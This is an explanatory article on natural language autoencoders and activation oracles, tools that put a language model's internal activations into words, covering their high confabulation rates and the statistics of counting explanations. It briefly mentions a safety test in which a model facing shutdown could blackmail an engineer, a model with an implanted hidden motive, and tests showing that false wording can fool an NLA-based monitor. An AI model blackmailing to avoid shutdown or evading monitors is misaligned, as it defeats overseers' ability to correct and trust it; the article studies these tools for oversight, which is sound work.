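# Reading many explanations of a language model's internal states instead of trusting one

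## How tools describe a model's internal state in words

A large language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes a huge quantity of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers mean. Some interpretability tools now take a list of these numbers from inside the model and return an explanation in a few English sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these tools "activation verbalisers".

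Most of the evidence on how far to trust such sentences comes from two of these tools. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a model to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models at the AI company Anthropic, one to describe the numbers and one to recover them from the description. Slava Chalnev independently published a closely related design the same spring. Many of the sentences these tools write are false, so it helps to know exactly how the tools produce them.

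### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a stored list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list, using the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

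Every layer mixes in content from earlier tokens, so the activation at a comma can carry information about the topic of the paragraph, the language of the conversation or the word the model is likely to produce next. The activation has no labels showing where each piece of information is stored. A 2,000-token conversation in a 60-layer model also produces 120,000 activations to look at.

### From activation to text and back

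*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle, which forces the network to find a compact description. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the narrow middle is a passage of English. An NLA starts with three copies of one language model. The target model is the one under study, and its weights stay frozen. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text, called the explanation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone.

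1. The target model reads some text. The researcher takes the activation *h* at one chosen layer for one token and scales it to length one.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector in "4-5 text snippets". The prompt contains one placeholder token. Where the verbalizer would normally use that token's embedding, the software inserts *h*, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer sees nothing else of the original text.
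3. The verbalizer writes an explanation *z* at temperature 1, meaning that it draws each next token at random with exactly the probabilities it has computed. A second run on the same activation will usually give a different explanation.
4. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads *z* inside a second fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then a constant shift) converts its activation at the last token into a guess, *ĥ*.

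Training makes the guess as close as possible to the original. The quantity to minimize is the average squared distance between the two vectors, taken over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer might sample for each:

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

In the released NLAs, the guess also has length one, so the squared distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. The squared distance is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles.

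The reconstructor is trained on this error by ordinary regression, with an explanation as the input and the true activation as the target. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, because its output is a string of sampled words and the error cannot be backpropagated through random sampling. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the verbalizer write several explanations of the same activation, scored each by how accurately the reconstructor recovered the activation from it, and trained the verbalizer to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

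The usual score for the finished pair is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from predicting the average for every input. Suppose that error is 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24. The FVE is then 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7. An FVE of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the explanations helped no more than the average would.

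Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs on three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. NLAs for smaller open models have FVEs in the same range. The Hugging Face model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists 0.752 for a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.75 from rerunning the recipe on three open models.

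FVE compares vectors and doesn't measure whether sentences are accurate, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the explanation is true. It also covers only one layer. The three Claude NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer can affect what the explanations mention. When the same team audited a model with an implanted hidden motive, an NLA just before the midpoint produced terms for that motive, but NLAs at the two-thirds mark did not.

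### Why training starts from another model's summaries

The loss doesn't reward readable English, so a verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that carries the vector perfectly but means nothing to a person. The more immediate problem is that an ordinary copy of the target model has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a token embedding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies, training was unstable and the verbalizer produced nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

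They fixed this by first teaching both halves, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, a style. They cut off text snippets at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, with a focus on what it "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut. One snippet about Korean history breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the formal chronicle style, the arrests of 1519 and the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer then learned to produce such summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, put the number of snippets at roughly 500,000.

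This warm start alone typically brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it further. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started writing style helps keep the text legible during this stage.

The verbalizer was first trained on summaries that Claude wrote from the text alone, without seeing any activations, so it began by learning one model's guesses about what another might be attending to. This introduces a bias that nobody has fully measured. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "leads the witness". Features of those summaries remain at the end of training. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, observe that the public NLAs tend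 to write three paragraphs, two on the wider context and a last one on the token itself. Much of an NLA's output therefore reads like commentary on a document, even when the researcher wants to learn about the model.

### Asking a question instead

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, trained on examples with known answers to respond to questions about activations. It has no reconstructor and no reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues give it a prompt made up of a label such as "Layer 18:", one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the network, the software rescales each activation to the length of the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder, then adds it to that vector. The oracle can take a single activation or a run of them.

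The oracle's training set held about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, such as what tone the assistant had been told to use. Others were yes/no questions made from existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on problems unlike any of these. In one test, they gave it activations from a model that another team had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it, and asked the oracle for the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

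An oracle is convenient when the researcher already knows what to ask. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a typical use. The experimenters gave an oracle activations from three depths in the model and asked whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". They asked with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may be biased towards whichever option comes last, and compared the oracle's scores for the two words.

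The question is also the weak point, because an oracle asked about "evaluation" can give a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question changed scores by as much as 10%. Their NLAs get no such hint, so the researchers give more weight to a theme that appears unprompted. In a shorter account of the oracles, Anthropic warns that an oracle may also make inferences that the model did not. For example, a model may have registered several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and an oracle that receives those facts may draw the conclusion itself. An NLA's verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could do the same.

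*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes an oracle's answer as "a sentence of plain text with no sign of certainty". An NLA explanation also has no confidence score.

### Three kinds of claim in one explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and ran their NLA on the line break that follows. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The excerpts below come from the NLA's explanation, which is five short paragraphs long. A claim here means one assertion that someone could in principle check.

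| Excerpt from the explanation | What the claim is about | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| "poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" | The input text | Roughly right: the prompt is a light rhyming couplet |
| "Can you fix this poem? I need some rhymes" (offered as a quotation) | The input text | False: the prompt has no such line |
| 'Final token "rabbit" followed by newline' | The input text | Half false: the newline is there, the rabbit is not |
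| "likely about a rabbit character" | What the activation encodes | Cannot settle it |
| 'sets up completion like "Because that's what rabbits do"' | What the model is doing or intends | Cannot settle it, though the next line did end in "rabbit" |

Anyone with the transcript can check a claim about the input text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, says that errors in such claims are easy to catch, but that errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify.

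The rabbit example shows why it helps to separate the kinds of claim an explanation makes. The word "rabbit" had not appeared anywhere in the prompt by the line break, so the third excerpt is wrong as a description of the text. But the word came later, so the excerpt may reflect something the activation does encode. A reader who discarded every explanation with a textual error would have missed this.

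Researchers need a second tool to check what an activation encodes. A common choice is a linear probe, a small classifier fitted directly to activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audits whether claims are true of the activation, and explicitly does not assess whether they describe the computation that follows.

Finding out whether a model has the decision or plan that an explanation describes requires an experiment on the model. Šekrst and Geld give a hypothetical example in which an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words could be right even if the model is making no such decision. For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse"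 and adding "house" and "cheese" to match. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. This intervention provides decent evidence that something like a plan for the rhyme existed at that point.

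The sorting is not always clear. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer intends to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. One NLA explanation from that test contains the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This could mean that the text looks contrived, that the activation encodes contrivance, or that the model suspects a test. A reader can judge from the transcript whether the text looks contrived. The last reading is the one that matters for safety, but a reader cannot confirm it from the transcript.

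### Believing one explanation or counting many

A researcher who finds that sentence can accept it as true and report that the model knew. That report would rest on one randomly sampled text from one token at one layer, and on the kind of claim that is hardest to check.

A reader can treat a sentence in one explanation as a single mention of a theme and check how often the theme recurs. To do this, the reader collects explanations from many tokens and transcripts, marks those that mention the theme, and compares their share with the share in a setting where the theme should be rare. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, which is too much to read in full for long transcripts, so in practice the counts come from samples.

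Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for themes rather than individual claims, and one of their investigations shows why counting mentions helps. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The team took five such transcripts, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched their explanations for language names. Mentions of the answer's language appeared persistently, well before the model began answering, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The verbalizer could have made up any single mention, but if it merely tended to bring up foreign languages, it would have named the wrong ones too.

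## How often single explanations are wrong, and why the tool's own score does not show it

A single mention is weak evidence because verbalizers often confabulate, meaning they write fluent claims that are false or unsupported. Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and judged 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations to be unsupported or contradicted by the source text. NLAs with error rates like these still reconstruct activations well, so researchers can't use a good reconstruction score to decide which claims to believe.

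### What the 76–93% figure counts

The test used 1,344 texts, 112 for each of twelve classification tasks on properties such as topic, sentiment and verb tense. For each text, the researchers took the activation at the last token and had the NLA explain it in at most 150 tokens. A judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then read the text alongside the explanation, split the explanation into separate claims and gave each claim one of four verdicts:

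- *Supported*: the text states or implies the claim. The judge has to quote the evidence.
- *Contradicted*: the text is incompatible with the claim. Here too the judge has to quote the evidence.
- *Unsupported*: the text doesn't settle the claim either way.
- *Not assessed*: the claim predicts later text or describes the model's hidden computation.

The error rate, the share of assessed claims that are contradicted or unsupported, was 92.6% for the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. The two largest models had the lowest rates, but four models from three families are weak evidence that scale reduces errors. The contradicted or unsupported claims made up between 55% and 75% of the explanations' tokens.

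One source text reads in full, "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The Qwen explanation calls the man Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell, in what looks like a quotation. The judge marked the invented names as contradicted. A reader would still learn from the explanation that the text reveals someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames resemble the true one.

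A claim counts as unsupported if the snippet doesn't contain it, even if it is true of the world or of the longer document the snippet came from. This is more likely with short texts. The line about Jonn Hart has twelve words, so an explanation several times that length is likely to include claims that go beyond it. The rate of unsupported claims might be lower on long documents, which have more sentences that could support a claim.

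The figure is designed not to penalize correct claims about what the model expects next. The judge marks a claim such as "a verb should follow" as "not assessed", which excludes it from the calculation. But the judge probably counts some of these claims as errors, because verbalizers often write an expected word as though it had already appeared. For example, a judge following these rules could mark the premature "rabbit" in the couplet explanation as contradicted. It is unclear how much of the 76–93% comes from cases like this.

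The exclusion also limits the figure to claims that a reader can check against the text, which leaves out claims such as "the model suspects a test". Šekrst and Geld recommend that researchers publish the error rate on checkable claims and assume that the rate on uncheckable ones is at least as high. This is a sensible precaution, but they point out that a verbalizer may not confabulate equally often about both.

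The same explanations were still useful. When the judge model saw only an explanation and a multiple-choice question about the source text, it answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly. It also picked the true next 32 tokens out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of the wrong claims must therefore leave the subject of the text recognizable.

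### Themes are right more often than details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at which claims go wrong. They ran their Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims, decide whether each was true and sort them by how specific they were. One of the documents was about Korean historical records, and the claims about it show the three levels:

- A theme: the content "concerns Joseon dynasty historical records".
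- An entity: the text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong.
- A detail: the text contains a particular quotation.

The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about specifics. Zhang and Turner, whose initialization study appeared two months later, give the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For the Korean document, the NLA produced the claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The document was about records of that kind but did not include that source.

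A theme is also easier to get right by luck. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* offers a way to quantify this. If μ(c) is the share of activations that a claim c is true of, the informativeness of the claim is

I(c) = −log μ(c)

A claim that is true of every activation, such as "the model is processing text", has an informativeness of zero. If one document in ten is about history, the claim "this is about history" carries about 3.3 bits, and a blind guess would be right one time in ten. A claim naming a source that appears in one document in a million carries about 20 bits, and a blind guess would almost never be right. Some of the gap between 64% for themes and 24% therefore arises because themes are less specific and so easier to guess, though more than a third of them are still wrong.

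Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that true claims recur across neighbouring tokens more often than false ones. Their judge missorted some claims, so small differences between the levels, such as 28% against 24%, don't mean much.

### More training has not lowered the error rate

None of the three teams that tracked confabulation found that it decreases as an NLA gets better at reconstruction, but they disagree about what happens instead.

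Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims about the text stays roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues reran the published recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and found that confabulation rose with FVE, by up to 11 percentage points over the warm start. They also report correlations with FVE of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models, but these are for an index that combines the error rate with a count of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and repetition. The correlations therefore don't measure how closely false claims alone track FVE.

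Zhang and Turner found the steepest decline. In their NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that a judge accepted as true of the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end of reinforcement learning.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- **The models.** The flat rate comes from Claude models, and the rising rates come from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.
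- **The scoring rules.** Lek's team counted a claim as an error if the text didn't support it. Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim from 0 to 1, with instructions to give partial credit generously and to skip any claim whose truth it couldn't determine.
- **The warm start.** Claude wrote the initial summaries for Anthropic and for Zhang and Turner. Lek's team used summaries from a smaller Qwen model.
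- **The amount of data.** Zhang and Turner trained on 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the configuration they started from.

Anthropic has released NLAs only for open models, so outsiders can't settle the matter by running one judge over all of these systems. The rise looks credible for small open models, because two teams found it with different judges, but it is less clear that it happens in larger ones. The flat rate is also a little odd, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, because they found that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do. That should push the verbalizer toward writing fewer false claims.

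Training does make explanations more informative, even as they become less accurate. Lek's team tested this with pairs of similar texts. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share nearly every word but have different answers to the question of who lent the book. For each pair, the judge answered once with the explanation of the right text and once with the explanation of its near-twin. The team then compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer:

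log [ p(correct | right explanation) / p(correct | twin's explanation) ]

An explanation that conveys only that somebody lent a book would score zero. The average score was 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm start, depending on the model, and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within the first few hundred training steps. Most of the rise came from the second half of the comparison, meaning the twin's explanation became more misleading. The verbalizers were writing text more specific to its own source, and a larger share of it was wrong.

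### Activation oracles and the wording of the question

These studies don't report a comparable claim-by-claim error rate for activation oracles, but Anthropic's team had two problems when it built its own. The team started with NLA verbalizers, or with models trained to reproduce the text before an activation, and then trained them to answer questions from one fairly narrow dataset.

Simple rewordings of a question, such as asking "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" instead of "Why did the assistant answer with this?", changed scores by about 10%. A researcher who asks one question about test transcripts and a slightly different one about user transcripts could find a difference in scores that comes entirely from the wording.

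The oracles' answers also included confident fabrications. Given an activation from an exchange about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle generated the explanation that users choose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it is "sticky" in their minds. The exchange had nothing to do with memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such fabrications harder to interpret than an NLA's, because the question put to the oracle may have suggested them.

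Some oracles failed more obviously: after two or three million training examples of reproducing earlier text, they ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the text instead. The researchers think their minimal training recipe worsened both the inventions and the sensitivity to wording, so a better-trained oracle might do better. But others have reported the same two failures, and a more fluent oracle's errors would not necessarily be easier to detect.

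### Why a good reconstruction does not certify a claim

An NLA's reconstruction score does not show whether its explanations are true. If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a passage of English, the passage must contain a good deal of information about that activation, but what it says may still be false.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify a state without describing it correctly. In their example about softening bad news, the mention of words like "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. In that case, deleting the claim that the model is deciding to soften the news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector, which might be very little.

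In earlier work at Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They had evidence that the model first represented "Texas" and then produced "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the internal component for Texas and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If their account of the intermediate step had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way. A reconstruction score does not test any such prediction about what the model will do.

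Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation gave researchers a vector that changed the model's rhyme. One could take this as evidence that the descriptive words matter, but Šekrst and Geld take it to show that "rabbit" points the reconstructor to a particular region of activation space. Researchers learned what the state in that region does by steering the model and watching its output, and a false description that pointed to the same region would have earned the same score.

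The argument seems logically sound, but it relies on an idealized case in which a false clause doesn't lower the score at all. Researchers have tested in at least four ways how much false claims lower a real NLA's score.

#### Starting from false summaries

Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm start. One learned from Claude's usual summaries. For the other, they told Claude to write nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false.

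The false summaries put the second NLA far behind at first, with an FVE of 0.33 compared with 0.61 for the ordinary NLA. By the end of reinforcement learning, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.70, but the judge accepted only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims as true, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's.

Reinforcement learning did remove some faults from the explanations. In another run, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every summary calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of 780 training steps. They think it stopped because explanations have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same every time takes up space without helping the reconstructor. This pressure would not remove a false claim that does help the reconstructor.

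The false summaries weren't entirely false, which complicates the experiment. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words about the end of the text may therefore be enough for most of the score, even if the rest of the explanation is wrong. The study also covers only one small model.

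#### Deleting claims one at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, the error grew more when they deleted a true claim than when they deleted a false one, and more when the false claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. Both patterns were noisy within individual transcripts, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim.

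Šekrst and Geld think the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. A false claim about the wrong king of the right dynasty still points it towards Korean history, whereas a false claim about baking does not. True claims help it more because they are, on average, the closest. The deletion test can't rule this out. It also covered only claims about the text, so it can't show how the reconstructor treats claims about what the model intends.

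A separate experiment in the same NLA paper fits this reading. The team had a model rewrite explanations to see whether the FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French made little difference, but making them coherent by removing contradictory claims lowered the FVE substantially. At most one of several contradictory claims can be true, so some of the material that had been helping the reconstructor was probably false. The three names for Jonn Hart may work the same way, since each is wrong but together they narrow down what sort of name it is.

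#### Changing one claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* separates the two abilities directly, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test replaces a human monitor with the NLA's own reconstructor. Given an activation *h* and a candidate account *c*, the reconstructor builds a vector *ĥ(c)* from the account, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

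score(c) = cos(ĥ(c), h)

This setup favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation, which a human monitor could not read. The test used 40 real chatbot conversations. In each, it treated the NLA's own explanation as the true one and compared it with up to eight rival explanations.

The correct explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat copies of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. In one such copy, the user's question about trademark compliance became a question about copyright compliance, and every other word stayed the same. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, which puts the result about one and a half standard errors above chance. Changing two or four claims instead of one made little difference, with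 results between 56% and 64% across the three versions.

The vector rebuilt from an unedited explanation already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Making one claim false added 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 and substituting another conversation's explanation added almost 24. On the squared-distance scale used in training, the error rises from roughly 0.1456 to 0.1464 for the false claim and to about 0.61 for the wrong conversation. Training on this error therefore strongly rewards the verbalizer for describing the right conversation, but gives it almost no reward for writing "trademark" rather than "copyright".

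The test assumes that the NLA's unedited explanation is true, but Lek's team judged 92.6% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA to be unsupported or contradicted. If that rate holds for these conversations, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and no monitor could do better than chance on those. So the 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones. But the tiny change in angle still shows that replacing a single claim barely affects the score, whichever version is true.

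The sample was also small. A language model wrote the altered accounts, and a judge confirmed that the meaning had really changed in only 48% of those meant to change one claim, which left 35 usable conversations from one NLA.

#### Flipping claims at scale

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* applies a similar edit to many more claims, also on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit changes one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative and measures the drop in a rescaled reconstruction score:

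r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations, so r̃ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. In the audit, a claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers r̃ by more than a chosen threshold.

The explanations had a good average score (r̃ = 0.84), but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The score stayed high when the explanations were reworded but fell sharply when the researcher hid the content words. The reconstructor uses the general meaning of the passage.

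A claim can be true and still make no difference to the reconstruction, so the 2% figure does not mean that 98% of the claims were false. The figure is also a lower bound, because in a control test that used a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction picked up the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%, although the control worked differently from the main test and the correction is crude. Even at 7.5%, the score would give no information about more than nine in ten specific claims.

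The details may not be in the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general topic. If a verbalizer has learned to write specific-sounding sentences but the vector holds few specifics, it has to add details that the vector doesn't contain. That would also explain much of the gap between themes and details in Anthropic's data.

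A worse failure appeared in a small artificial setting where the exact contents of every activation were known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor still relied on. Dependence on this wording was between 0.53 and 0.89 for the original reconstructors but only between 0.08 and 0.23 when a separately trained reconstructor read the same explanations, while true claims kept their effect.

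Full-sized NLAs have shown little sign of such codes so far. Anthropic's paraphrases barely reduced the FVE. When an outside model reworded the explanations in the study built around the trademark example, the median loss was only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's account, although about one rewrite in twenty lost more than 25%. The released NLAs' explanations appear to be inaccurate but written in fairly ordinary English.

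The reconstruction score also offers little protection against deliberate deception. In the same paper's adversarial test, an editor looked for false wording that kept the score high, and avoided about 87% of the penalty that the lie would otherwise have incurred. An auditor who trusted the explanations with the highest reconstruction scores could be deceived this way.

### Attempts to train the errors out

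*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes two attempts to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. One kept only the best of several sampled explanations for further training, and the other used reinforcement learning with a reward for each grounded clause. Both improved the metric they were optimizing, but an independent audit found no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizers had merged and repackaged their sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

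Another approach in the paper, called RECAP, changes the target model instead. During the target's training, small linear predictors learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and the target learns to keep those facts readable. In the artificial setting, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they got 44% to 46% right, compared with almost none without RECAP. A probe could read the facts much more reliably than the verbalizer could state them. RECAP works only for facts chosen in advance and requires further training of the target model, so it is of little use to an auditor who has a finished model and doesn't know which facts to look for.

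Lek and colleagues keep the target model fixed and change the reward. They start from a blind spot in the usual one. Many different activations may be compatible with the same explanation. If *μ* is the average of those activations, the smallest error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

The score depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that correctly narrows this down to "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the error is 2 with or without the explanation. The verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative statement.

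The alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor the noisy version and the explanation. The reconstructor then has to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between east and north, "east or west" is now useful because it rules out north. The verbalizer's reward sums the reconstructor's performance across many noise levels, so information can raise the reward even if it leaves the average unchanged.

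The new reward still doesn't check claims against the text, but it reduced confabulation on all three models. The table shows the share of assessed claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Rerun of the standard recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | No released NLA | 81.3% | 72.8% |

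The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because the same team trained both sets of NLAs with the same kind of summaries. Flow-NLA lowered the error rate by 12, 17 and 9 percentage points. The explanations stayed about as useful on average, although predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus. Flow-NLA helps mostly by preventing the rise in errors that standard training causes, which keeps the error rate near or below its already high level after the warm start.

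Lek's team also considered rewarding the verbalizer for agreeing with the source text. This would target the errors directly, but they warn that it would pull explanations away from what the activation alone contains. The verbalizer could score well by summarizing the text better, but the researcher can already read the text. Its claims about the model's unstated expectations and suspicions might be no more accurate than before, and researchers might find them harder to doubt because its checkable claims were right more often.

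Even with Flow-NLA's best result, on Gemma-3-12B, about three in five of the assessed claims had no support in the text or contradicted it.

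## What combining many explanations corrects and what it leaves

A verbalizer that gets most of its claims wrong can still measure a difference between two sets of transcripts. When we count the explanations that mention one concept, the error that matters is how often the concept appears when it shouldn't. Nearly every explanation may contain a made-up name, while almost none falsely report that the model suspects it is being tested. If such false reports are equally common in both sets, subtracting one count from the other removes that error.

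### Why the background rate cancels

Take a concept such as "this is a test". Three numbers determine how often explanations mention it:

- π is the share of activations that encode the concept.
- *s* is the probability that an explanation mentions the concept when the activation encodes it.
- *f* is the background rate, the probability that an explanation mentions the concept when the activation doesn't encode it.

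Activations that encode the concept contribute *s*π to the mention rate, and the remaining 1 − π contribute *f*(1 − π). The mention rate *r* is the sum:

r = sπ + f(1 − π) = f + (s − f)π

Now compare two conditions, A and B, for which *s* and *f* are the same. The standalone *f* appears in both rates, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

r_A − r_B = (s − f)(π_A − π_B)

Suppose the verbalizer mentions the concept half the time when it is there (s = 0.5) and 5% of the time when it isn't (f = 0.05). The concept is present in 40% of activations in condition A and 10% in condition B. The mention rates are

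r_A = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.23

r_B = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.095

The observed gap is 13.5 percentage points, which is 0.45 times the true gap of 30.

A researcher usually doesn't know *s* or *f*, but as long as *s* is larger than *f*, the condition with the higher mention rate has more activations that encode the concept. The observed gap in mention rates also understates the true gap, because *s* − *f* can't exceed 1.

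The rates themselves are harder to interpret. In the example, 23% of the explanations mention the concept, but 40% of the activations encode it. Ratios can mislead too. The concept is four times as common in A as in B, but explanations mention it only 2.4 times as often, because the background rate *f* inflates both counts. If *f* were zero, the ratio would be exactly right, but the difference would still be half its true size.

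Someone who did know *s* and *f* could recover the true share by rearranging the formula:

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way. They can measure a test's error rates on people whose illness they have confirmed by other means. Researchers studying a model's suspicions rarely have activations for which they know the right answer.

The example also shows why a single mention is hard to interpret. In condition A, 87% of the mentions come from activations that encode the concept (0.20 out of 0.23), but in condition B only 53% do (0.05 out of 0.095). A reader who doesn't yet know π can't tell whether a mention is good evidence or nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

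All of this depends on *s* and *f* being equal in the two conditions. If test transcripts contain more words like "benchmark" than user transcripts do, *f* is probably higher for the tests, and the extra mentions won't cancel.

### Measured values of *s* and *f*

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring both numbers. The researchers used twelve fine-tuned models that each hint at a secret word but never state it. These were three versions of each of four open models, one for "moon", one for "ship" and one for "snow". The researchers gave all three versions the same prompts, none of which contained the words, and applied the NLA verbalizer released for the original model.

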